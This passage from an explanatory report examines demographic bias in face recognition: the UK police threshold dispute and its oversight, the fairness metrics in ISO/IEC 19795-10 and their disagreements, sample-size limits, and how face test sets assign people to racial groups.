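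### The higher threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under were more likely to return incorrect matches. According to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the gaps significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the lower threshold was restored.

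Those two percentages count searches that returned any possible match, right or wrong. Suppose that out of 100 searches, 56 returned a possible match at the original threshold and 14 did at the higher one. If only 14 of the original 56 included the right person, the higher threshold might have removed 42 false leads without losing any correct ones. If 50 included the right person, it lost at least 36 correct leads. To tell these cases apart, police would need to know how many candidates investigators later confirmed at each threshold. In the laboratory's searches, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications by about 7 percentage points. The loss in police work was probably larger, because poor photographs tend to lower the scores of correct matches.

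The forces' complaint may therefore have been justified. But their choice left some groups at greater risk of false matches than others, and the people at risk had no say in that decision. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold the system now uses. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, TPIR was 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.8. If the Home Office took its figure from these results, the operational threshold is probably 0.8 or lower, where FPIR for Black women was at least 9.9 percent.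 The Home Office says the demographic gaps at the operational setting arise "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates those figures.

More recent figures also suggest a low threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a face comparison vendor's account of an official inspection, reports that UK police ran 291,341 searches of this type in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The total is close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 searches a month on the national database, so the two probably cover mostly the same searches. If so, the threshold that had cut possible matches to 14 percent of searches was not in general use that year.

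### Human checks and outside oversight

The Home Office's main reply to the test is that people, not the algorithm, make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. According to the police chiefs' documents, as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

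The laboratory did not test the human checks. These checks are also hardest for false candidates that pass a threshold, because they are the strangers who look most like the person in the photograph.

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how police use these searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence and not evidence. Some did too little further checking before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers acted inappropriately because they relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found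 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. The safeguard the Home Office relied on to make up for the algorithm's bias was therefore unreliable in at least some cases.

Oversight bodies objected most to the secrecy. Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office published the test only in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only about a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office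 and police, and asked for urgent clarity.

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the local officials who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case. It said this was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported. The commissioners also said that policing could not "mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, similarly said that research needed to be published promptly. Without the test results, outside bodies could not have questioned the decision to restore the lower threshold.

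In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition and a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says this body will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If police had to disclose their threshold and each group's error rates at that threshold, the body could check a future change of this kind.

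### The replacement algorithm

The police were using old software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says the later versions are more accurate and much less biased. In NIST's tests, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 percent with a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5 percent with one from 2024.

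The Home Office chose to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a second laboratory test says that Idemia's algorithm will run in a new national face matching service. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it in operation early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. It is unclear whether police now use it. The inspectors found in November that the algorithm in use was still biased, which suggests that the old software remained in use at least during their inspection.

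The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers' photographs and a database of the same size. Idemia's scores run on a different scale. The right person never scored below 3981 and no one else scored above 3051, so any threshold between those scores gave a TPIR of 100 percent and an FPIR of zero for every group.

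Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, FPIR was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At 7727, the algorithm found 90.2 percent of Black women and 98.3 percent of Asian men. It missed Black women most often at this strict threshold, whereas Cognitec's algorithm at 0.9 missed Black men most often. A police force therefore cannot assume that a new algorithm will fail the same people as the old one.

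The perfect score may be partly due to the test being too easy. Blurred photographs would lower the scores of correct matches, and a database of 19 million images would probably contain strangers with higher scores than any in the test. Either change could close the gap between 3051 and 3981, and police would again have to choose between misses and false positives. The Home Office told journalists that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias" but did not mention that this depends on the threshold.

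The results where Idemia's new algorithm made mistakes are better evidence for it. At a threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 2.0 percent, its rate was 2.4 percent for Black subjects and 1.5 percent for white subjects. Cognitec's algorithm, at an overall FPIR of 2.7 percent, had rates of 5.5 percent for Black subjects and 0.04 percent for white subjects. Even if police photographs prove too poor for an error-free setting, Idemia's algorithm would probably spread its false positives much more evenly than Cognitec's. The Home Office says it will choose the settings using the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor how the service performs for different groups.

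## The ISO standard and the formulas for summarising group differences

The UK police test produced two error rates for each of six groups at five thresholds. A buyer comparing dozens of algorithms can't easily weigh that many figures, so researchers have proposed formulas that combine the error rates of several groups into one number. Which of two systems scores as fairer can depend on the formula, and the international standard for these tests does not specify which one to use.

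### What the standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), which covers tests of biometric systems. These systems recognise people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints.

Before the test starts, the tester must write a plan naming the groups, the error rates, the measure of difference between groups and the size of difference that would matter. The plan must also give a target sample size and the acceptable risks of reporting a gap that is only chance and of missing a real one. Committing to all this in advance makes it harder for a vendor to pick the most flattering measure afterwards. The tester must also report how the test differs from real use. In the UK test, that would include the sharper photographs and the much smaller database.

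For two groups, the standard describes a difference and a ratio. If the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 10 percent in one group and 20 percent in another, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is two. For more than two groups, it offers the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. Öztürk and colleagues note that the standard calls for differences and ratios for each group but prescribes no single fairness score. While the committee was still drafting, Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, described scores that merge false matches and false non-matches as "now deprecated". The published standard covers these scores in an annex that testers do not have to follow.

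The standard also sets no limit on the size of a gap, leaving that to regulators and buyers. A vendor who complies with it has measured the gap properly, but the gap may still be large. ISO already lists the standard as due for revision.

### Four measures of a gap

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the rates of one kind of error in *n* groups, all at the same threshold. The two simplest measures are the largest difference *D* and the largest ratio *R*:

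$$D=x_{\max}-x_{\min}\qquad R=\frac{x_{\max}}{x_{\min}}$$

The difference between two groups' error rates gives the number of extra errors per hundred comparisons. It makes nearly every gap in false matches look tiny, because good matchers make so few false matches. For example, the Imperial algorithm's 200-fold gap between Somali and Polish men is a difference of less than one percentage point, so the ratio describes it better.

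But the ratio depends heavily on the lowest rate, which is often calculated from only a few errors. If the best-off group has no errors, the ratio is undefined. This happens with good algorithms. Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* reports Paravision's statement that three vendors in NIST's top 25 had a group with no false matches.

A third measure, *W*, replaces the lowest rate with the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the rates multiplied together:

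$$W=\frac{x_{\max}}{(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)^{1/n}}$$

According to *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)* (Solano, Peña and colleagues, 2024), NIST made this change because the minimum is not robust. With three groups, doubling the lowest rate halves *R* but lowers *W* by only about a fifth. But a single zero still makes the geometric mean zero, which Vemury and Howard listed as an unsolved problem in the draft standard.

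The Gini coefficient, *G*, comes from the study of income inequality. It averages the differences between all pairs of groups and divides by the mean rate, $\bar{x}$:

$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

*G* is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. The factor *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects for a downward bias when there are few groups. *G* is still defined when one group's rate is zero, but not when every group's rate is zero, because the mean is then zero.

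NIST compared measures like these in a draft report, NIST IR 8429, in July 2022. It found none of them ideal and treated *W* as the leading candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Almost all algorithms had a *W* between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but for false matches it ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. One vendor, Corsight, had a *W* of 20.63 for false matches, so some group in NIST's data had about twenty times the typical rate. Corsight announced that its false match rate was equal for men and women in the Black and white test groups, but that comparison covered fewer groups than NIST's figure did.

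The draft also discusses a weakness of relative measures when errors are rare. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 1 and 10 in a million in two groups, and another has 1,000 and 2,000 in a million. The first algorithm has a ratio of 10, compared with 2 for the second, even though its false match rates are far lower in both groups. NIST now publishes several measures side by side for each algorithm, along with the lowest and highest group rates.

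### The formulas applied to the UK police test

The table gives the four measures for the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in the UK police test, at two of the thresholds the National Physical Laboratory used.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FPIR, white subjects | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| FPIR, Asian subjects | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| FPIR, Black subjects | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Largest difference, *D* | 5.5 points | 39.4 points |
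| Largest ratio, *R* | about 137 | 4.4 |
| Highest rate over geometric mean, *W* | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Gini coefficient, *G* | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The 0.8 setting is fairer according to the difference, but 0.7 is fairer according to the other three measures. All three groups have far fewer false positives at 0.8. The ratio is lower at 0.7 because moving from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the false positive rate almost 300-fold for white subjects and about ninefold for Black subjects.

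The difference is the better guide here to the harm that false positives do. In 1,000 searches for each group, Black subjects would have about 55 more false positives than white subjects at 0.8 and 394 more at 0.7. But the difference alone doesn't show how unevenly false positives are distributed at 0.8, where Asian and Black subjects would get more than 99 percent of them if police searched for each group equally often.

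The ratio is also the least stable of the relative measures. If the rate for white subjects had been 0.08 percent instead of 0.04, the ratio would have dropped to about 69, while *W* would have dropped only from 5.7 to 4.6 and the Gini coefficient would hardly have changed.

### Combining both kinds of error

Three further formulas each combine the gaps in false matches and false non-matches into one score. In each formula, a weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much the false match gap counts.

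$$\mathrm{FDR}=1-\left[\alpha D_{\mathrm{FMR}}+(1-\alpha)D_{\mathrm{FNMR}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{IR}=R_{\mathrm{FMR}}^{\,\alpha}\times R_{\mathrm{FNMR}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

$$\mathrm{GARBE}=\alpha G_{\mathrm{FMR}}+(1-\alpha)G_{\mathrm{FNMR}}$$

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel, at the Swiss research institute Idiap, proposed the first formula, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), in 2020. They wanted a single figure that took account of the trade-off between the two errors. A score of 1 means equal rates in every group. NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate (IR) in 2021. It uses ratios, so a large relative gap in rare errors still counts. Equal rates also score 1, but higher scores are worse.

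Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) proposed the third formula, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They first tested the other two formulas on real error rates, which they copied by hand from NIST's 2019 mugshot results for 126 algorithms. For each algorithm, the results gave a false match rate (FMR) and a false non-match rate (FNMR) for each of eight groups at a single threshold.

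With both errors weighted equally, more than 95 percent of the FDR scores fell between 0.9 and 1, because false matches are much rarer than false non-matches. In one algorithm's results, FMR ranged from 0.001 to 0.05 percent across groups and FNMR from 1.29 to 6.54 percent. Those figures give an FDR of 0.9735, which would rise only to 0.9738 if the fiftyfold gap in false matches disappeared. Howard and colleagues found that the false match gap typically made up half of the total only when α was 0.99 or more. A tester who sets α at 0.5 to treat the errors equally is therefore in effect measuring only the gap in false non-matches.

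The Inequity Rate does not have that problem. For the same algorithm it is about 16, the square root of the product of a fiftyfold gap and a fivefold gap. With equal weights, scores across all the algorithms ranged from 2.4 to 26.4. But the scale has no upper limit, so it is hard to say whether a score of 16 is bad, and the formula is undefined if any group has no errors.

Howard and colleagues derived three criteria from these results. Both kinds of error should affect the score in an understandable way at ordinary weights, the scale should have recognisable reference points, and the formula should work when a group has no errors. FDR fails the first criterion, and IR fails the other two. GARBE meets all three, with scores from 0.165 to 0.618 on the 126 algorithms. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) applied the same criteria to systems that recognise people by voice,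 and again only GARBE met all three.

GARBE's success is unsurprising because Howard and colleagues designed it to fix the faults they had found. None of the criteria concerns harm, and the UK figures show why that matters. A database search has no FMR or FNMR as such, but FPIR and the share of missed identifications can replace them. The table uses all six groups from the police test and weights both errors equally.

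| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FDR (1 is fairest) | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| IR (1 is fairest) | no value | no value |
| GARBE (0 is fairest) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

IR is undefined at both thresholds, because white men had an FPIR of 0.0 percent at 0.8 and Asian men and women had no recorded misses at 0.7. The FDR score is much better at 0.8. At 0.7, the score comes almost entirely from false positives, which are the more common error at that threshold, so the rarer error again has little effect on it.

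GARBE is nearly the same at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7. As the threshold drops, its false positive part falls from 0.72 to 0.41, but its missed identification part rises from 0.26 to 0.64. At 0.7, no group was missed in more than 0.5 percent of searches, and the Gini coefficient for misses is high only because the few that remain are unevenly spread across groups. GARBE gives this unevenness as much weight as the differences in false positive rates, which run from 8 to 72 percent.

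The choice of groups also changes the Gini coefficient. For false positives at 0.8, it is 0.57 with three ethnic groups and 0.72 when men and women are counted separately. Howard and colleagues warn that a tester could merge groups to make a system look fairer, and recommend stating the groups and their sizes with every score.

They also warn against choosing an algorithm by fairness alone, since software that never declares a match treats everyone equally but is useless. They suggest plotting each algorithm's GARBE against its overall FNMR and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both measures. This left only nine of the 126. Among these, an algorithm from Didi had an FNMR of 0.22 percent and a GARBE of 0.54, while one from Intellifusion had 0.38 percent and 0.37. A buyer can't choose between those two by formula and has to judge whether Intellifusion's more even errors are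 worth the extra false non-matches.

### When a certificate depends on the formula

The disagreement matters in practice when it determines whether software passes or fails. If a regulator ruled that no group's FPIR may be more than ten times another's, the UK police software would fail at a threshold of 0.8 and pass at 0.7. If the rule instead allowed a gap of at most ten percentage points, the software would pass at 0.8 and fail at 0.7. A vendor who could choose either the rule or the threshold could therefore get the software certified.

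Research in 2026 has addressed this problem. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applies several common measures to the same face recognition models and proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to quantify how inconsistent the results are. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, from the testing company Fime, compares 19 measures and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that research by Fime and its academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. Outside face recognition, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond base metric* that merging the results for many overlapping groups into one score is a modelling choice that people often overlook.

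The disagreement index can be high even when none of the measures is faulty. In the UK example, the difference and the ratio are both correct, but the difference shows how many more people are wrongly flagged, while the ratio shows how unevenly the risk falls. A certifier could avoid much of the problem by setting a maximum error rate for every group as well as a limit on the gap. With a maximum FPIR of 10 percent, for example, the software could not have passed at 0.7 by becoming worse for white people.

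### Chance and sample size

Small tests can produce gaps by chance, and a test with many comparisons can still be small if it includes few people. One unusual face or bad reference photograph may cause repeated errors, so ten comparisons of one person provide less information than one comparison of each of ten people. In 2019, NIST made 195 billion impostor pairs from fewer than 900,000 portraits.

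A standard approximation shows the size of the effect. If each of *N* people makes *m* attempts, and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same person, the data are worth about this many independent attempts:

$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 400 people, ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.2, the 4,000 attempts are worth about 1,430.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, deal with this by resampling people instead of comparisons. They randomly draw as many people as there are in the test, allowing repeats, and keep all of each person's results together. They then recalculate every group's error rate and record the largest change. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large that change can be by chance alone.

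In a simulation where every group had the same true FNMR of 2.5 percent, testing 400 people split into six groups gave a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, or a factor of more than 500 when expressed as a ratio. With 1,200 people, the margins shrank to 1.8 points and a factor of 2.8. The margin for ratios is so wide in small tests because some groups have hardly any errors to count.

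The margin also depends on the number of groups. With 400 people in three groups instead of six, it was 2.0 points. More groups mean fewer people in each and more chances for one of them to have an extreme result, so the largest gap tends to grow as a tester divides people more finely, even if the system treats everyone alike. NIST's 50 groups therefore need a very large test. Inequity in the false non-match rate (FNMR) is particularly hard to measure. Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar* reports that NIST needed more data to measure it because the group rates were so uncertain.

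Real gaps can still stand out from chance variation. Schuckers and colleagues also tested an open-source matcher on mugshots of 13,160 people. The overall FNMR was 2.96 percent, with an interval for chance variation from 2.02 to 3.90 percent. The rates for white people (5.30 percent) and women (5.66 percent) were well above that interval. The threshold was very loose, with an FMR of 10 percent, so these figures are weak evidence of how a matcher would perform in secure use.

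A group with no errors needs special care. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result can't reasonably rule out:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

At a threshold of 0.9, the UK police test had no false positives in 3,914 searches. If those searches were independent, the true FPIR could still be as high as 0.08 percent, or about 19 false positives in the 25,000 searches that police run each month. But the searches came from only 401 volunteers, and counting people instead of searches raises the limit to 0.75 percent, or nearly 190 false positives a month. The right limit probably lies between the two, though neither accounts for the much larger database that police use. For the 60 Black women in the test, counting people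 gives a limit of 5 percent.

Schuckers and colleagues replace a rate of zero with 1.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the group. This value is halfway between zero and the limit of 3/*n*. It keeps ratios usable, but the resulting ratio then depends largely on how many people the tester recruited.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas work on any list of error rates, but comparing their results between systems requires setting each system to the same overall error rate. A tester needs similarity scores to do this, so it isn't possible with models that answer only yes or no. The UK software's ratio went from 137 to 4.4 when only the threshold changed, so the ratios of two yes-or-no models could differ just as much without either model being more biased.

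Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by comparing whole score distributions. Solano and colleagues found that one such measure, the Distribution Fairness Index, missed gaps in accurate matchers because errors occur in the tail of the distribution, which contains too few scores to affect the index much. Their own index gives the tail a separate weight, which the tester has to choose. These measures depend on scores even more than threshold-based measures do.

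The groups also have to share a threshold. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) write in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that most face recognition research still reports each group's accuracy at the threshold that suits that group best. They include such results to allow comparison with earlier methods, but call the results overly optimistic and strongly discourage using them.

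Each comparison also needs a true answer. ISO limits the standard to recognition and excludes software that estimates emotion, gender or age, though the arithmetic would still work for age, which has a true answer. The standard's treatment of failures is easier to apply to multimodal models. Under the standard, testers measure group differences in how often a system fails to capture or enrol a face, separately from its recognition errors. An auditor could likewise report a chatbot's refusals for each group separately from its errors.

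## How test sets assign people to racial groups

Calculating a demographic gap requires first assigning each person to a group, and the main test sets do this in very different ways. NIST used official records, and the UK police test used people's own answers. Researchers built the other four sets in the table (RFW, FairFace, UTKFace and FHIBE) and have used them to audit multimodal models.

| Test set | Source of the label | Groups |
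|---|---|---|
| NIST mugshots | Police record | Race, including Asian, Black, white and American Indian |
| NIST's other photographs | Country of birth | 24 countries in seven regions |
| UK police test | The person's own answer | Asian, Black, white |
| RFW | Nationality for two groups, software for the other two | Asian, Indian, Caucasian, African |
| FairFace | Paid annotators, then a check with a model's help | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino |
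| UTKFace | Software, then one human annotator | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others |
| FHIBE | The person's own answer | 20 ancestry subregions in five regions |

### Official records and people's own answers

Documents record country of birth, so nobody has to judge a person's racial group from their face. But country of birth is a poor guide to ancestry in countries with many immigrants, so Grother and colleagues used only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. The mugshots are labeled with the race in the police record, which may be an officer's impression rather than the person's own answer.

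In the UK police test, volunteers described themselves using the Metropolitan Police's ethnicity codes, and the National Physical Laboratory merged the codes into three groups. It chose these groups because they are the largest in the national population and in arrest records. Another 24 of the 401 volunteers described themselves as mixed or other, and the test has no separate error rate for these categories.

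Even when people describe their own race, the tester decides how to combine their answers into groups. The laboratory's Asian group includes people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds. RFW has a separate Indian group, so its Asian group covers largely different people. This difference matters because the Imperial algorithm in NIST's tests made nearly four times as many false matches between Chinese men as between Indian men.

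### Labels taken from photographs

In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), Wang, Deng and colleagues built the RFW test set from celebrity photographs in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection that Microsoft discontinued over privacy violations (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). They selected Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in FreeBase, an online database. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++, a commercial program that estimates race from a photograph. They kept a person only if Face++ gave the same race for most of that person's pictures, and they checked some of the less certain images by hand.

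Indian celebrities are in the Indian group whatever they look like, but white or Black celebrities are included only if Face++ classifies them as white or Black. People whose appearance varies a lot between photographs may fail that test, and they are probably also harder for a face matcher to recognise. If so, the filter would make the Caucasian and African groups easier than the other two. Face++ is also one of the four commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested on RFW, so the company's software helped choose the faces used to test it.

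Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) took most of the 108,501 faces in FairFace from Flickr photographs because they wanted ordinary people as well as public figures. They started from US census categories and split some of them. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, although others often treat it as an ethnicity. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few faces from either group. An audit that uses FairFace's categories therefore cannot report on American Indians, who had the highest false match rate in NIST's mugshots.

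Kärkkäinen and Joo had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judge each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded it if the second group did not agree either. They then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same faces and re-checked by hand every face where the model's label differed from the workers' label.

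Agreement between two workers out of three is a weak test. If all three chose at random among the seven categories, at least two would still agree 39 percent of the time:

$$1-\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{5}{7}\approx 0.39$$

Real workers do better than that, but many difficult faces lie between two categories, such as white and Middle Eastern. When three workers choose between two categories, at least two always agree, even if all three are unsure. The later check would not catch a consistent mistake by the workers, because the model learned from their labels and would tend to repeat it.

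UTKFace has more than 20,000 faces from the internet. AICIP, the University of Tennessee laboratory that publishes it, says that an algorithm called DEX estimated each person's age, gender and race and that a human annotator checked the results. But ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page, from the makers of DEX, describes it as a method for estimating apparent age, so it is unclear where the race labels came from. The "Others" category combines Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

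*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) still uses these labels, unchanged, to audit how eight multimodal models judge strangers' faces. Only 83 of its 1,505 images are in the mixed category. Because *FairLens* reports the largest gap between any two groups, a few dozen people with little in common could determine a model's result. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge the mixed category as a limitation.

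### A test set built on consent

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) groups people by the ancestry they report. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories (Xiang, Andrews et al., 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Participants also reported their age, pronouns and skin tone. The researchers asked about ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries. A person who reports several ancestries counts in each of those groups.

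Self-reports can be false. Participants submitted their own photographs, often old ones, and the researchers suspected that some had sent pictures of other people to get paid. They removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched the internet more thoroughly for 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 (3.5 percent). Participants may have posted these pictures themselves, so finding them online doesn't prove fraud. The data vendors also paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged false claims to belong to those groups.

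Collecting images with consent is also expensive. The FHIBE project paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept about a third of them. Legal work, quality checks and a data platform added around $450,000, so each published image cost about $74, not counting the researchers' time. The dataset is still small for detailed comparisons. Half of its 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone have nine images or fewer. A system that made no mistakes on nine independent images could still have a true error rate of 28 percent.

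A poor choice of threshold can hide a gap between groups even when the labels are better. Xiang and colleagues compared face matchers across groups by setting a separate threshold for each subgroup, so that every subgroup had a false match rate of 0.1 percent, and then reported how many genuine pairs passed. As in the worked example with groups A and B, this hides any gap in false matches because the rate is set to be equal.

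The researchers also used FHIBE on two multimodal models, CLIP and BLIP-2. When CLIP chose among 16 captions about gender, it picked a gender-neutral one for 69 percent of images of people who use "he" and 38 percent of images of people who use "she". It often got gender wrong when a person's hairstyle was unusual for their pronouns, such as long hair on someone who uses "he". An audit without hairstyle labels could have found these errors but not their link to hairstyle.

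CLIP also disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones. This may be because participants in different regions took their photographs in different places. To separate the effect of the person from that of the setting, the researchers blacked out the people and ran the test again. CLIP became more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones, especially in images of people of African ancestry. It had apparently been using the presence of a person as a sign that the scene was outdoors.

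BLIP-2, an older multimodal language model, chose the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". When asked about a person's occupation, it gave some harmless answers, such as "teacher", but also answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", in patterns that matched stereotypes about gender and ancestry. The researchers also asked what crime the person had committed, which no photograph in the set could show. BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he".

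The researchers counted an answer as toxic if it contained a word from a fixed list. They also chose the questions that drew the most non-empty answers, so other wordings might have produced fewer toxic answers. Both models are several years old, so the percentages are not estimates for current assistants.

### How far the labels agree

Test sets that share category names may not apply them to the same people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared RFW and FairFace with two other sets, BFW and LAOFIW, using four categories: Black, white, Asian and South Asian. BFW's labels come largely from software. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) reports that BFW's makers ran classifiers on lists of names and then on the faces.

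Because the four sets contain different photographs, Khan and Fu compared their labels by training an image classifier on each set to learn how that set assigns race, then running all four classifiers on the same faces. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90 percent of the labels on other BFW photographs but only 64 percent of those in FairFace. The FairFace classifier did better on other sets, matching an average of 81 percent of their labels, compared with 86 percent of its own set's.

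They measured agreement among the four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. Khan and Fu then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, with two groups from the region associated with each of the four categories.

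| Ethnic group | Agreement among classifiers (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the range is wide. Khan and Fu conclude that the test sets partly encode stereotypes. They attribute the high agreement on Black faces to the narrow range of Black people in the sets, and agreement dropped when the classifiers were applied to photographs of Ethiopians. In RFW and BFW, which have several photographs of each person, the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about the same individuals, so the disagreements were not random.

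Some of this disagreement could come from differences in who is in each set rather than from conflicting ideas of race. To check, Khan and Fu split each set into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same set mostly agreed with each other more than classifiers from different sets did, despite having less training data. The difference was modest, at 3 to 9 percent on average. Classifiers from the same set also share its photographic style and mix of people, so the result supports conflicting ideas of race as an explanation but doesn't rule out the other one.

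The Ethiopian result matters for face recognition. NIST found the high false match rates among East Africans by grouping people by country of birth. If East Africans were instead split across several categories based on appearance, or combined with West Africans, averaging would hide much of that gap.

Khan and Fu cite earlier research which found that people's own racial identity affected how they classified others, and that observers agreed less about faces that were neither white nor Black. Annotators recruited in one country may therefore largely agree with one another but label faces differently from annotators elsewhere.

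### Skin tone in place of race

Some auditors group people by skin tone instead, with good reason. Skin tone affects how a camera exposes a face, so it is a plausible direct cause of errors such as the missed matches in NIST's underexposed border photographs. An instrument can also measure it without relying on one country's racial categories.

Auditors often estimate skin tone from photographs. Many use the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to the sun. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021) found that observers gave the same image substantially different ratings, even though they had example images to guide them and the researchers had corrected the colours.

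Software can calculate skin tone from the colours in an image, usually as the individual typology angle (ITA):

$$\mathrm{ITA}=\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

*L*\* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and *b*\* runs from blue to yellow. A larger angle means lighter skin. A face with a lightness of 65 and a *b*\* of 18 has an angle of about 40 degrees, which is in the usual "intermediate" band. If a darker exposure lowers the lightness to 55, the angle falls to about 16 degrees and the same person is classed as "tan". Krishnapriya and colleagues found automatic rating especially difficult when the photograph included no object of known colour for calibration.

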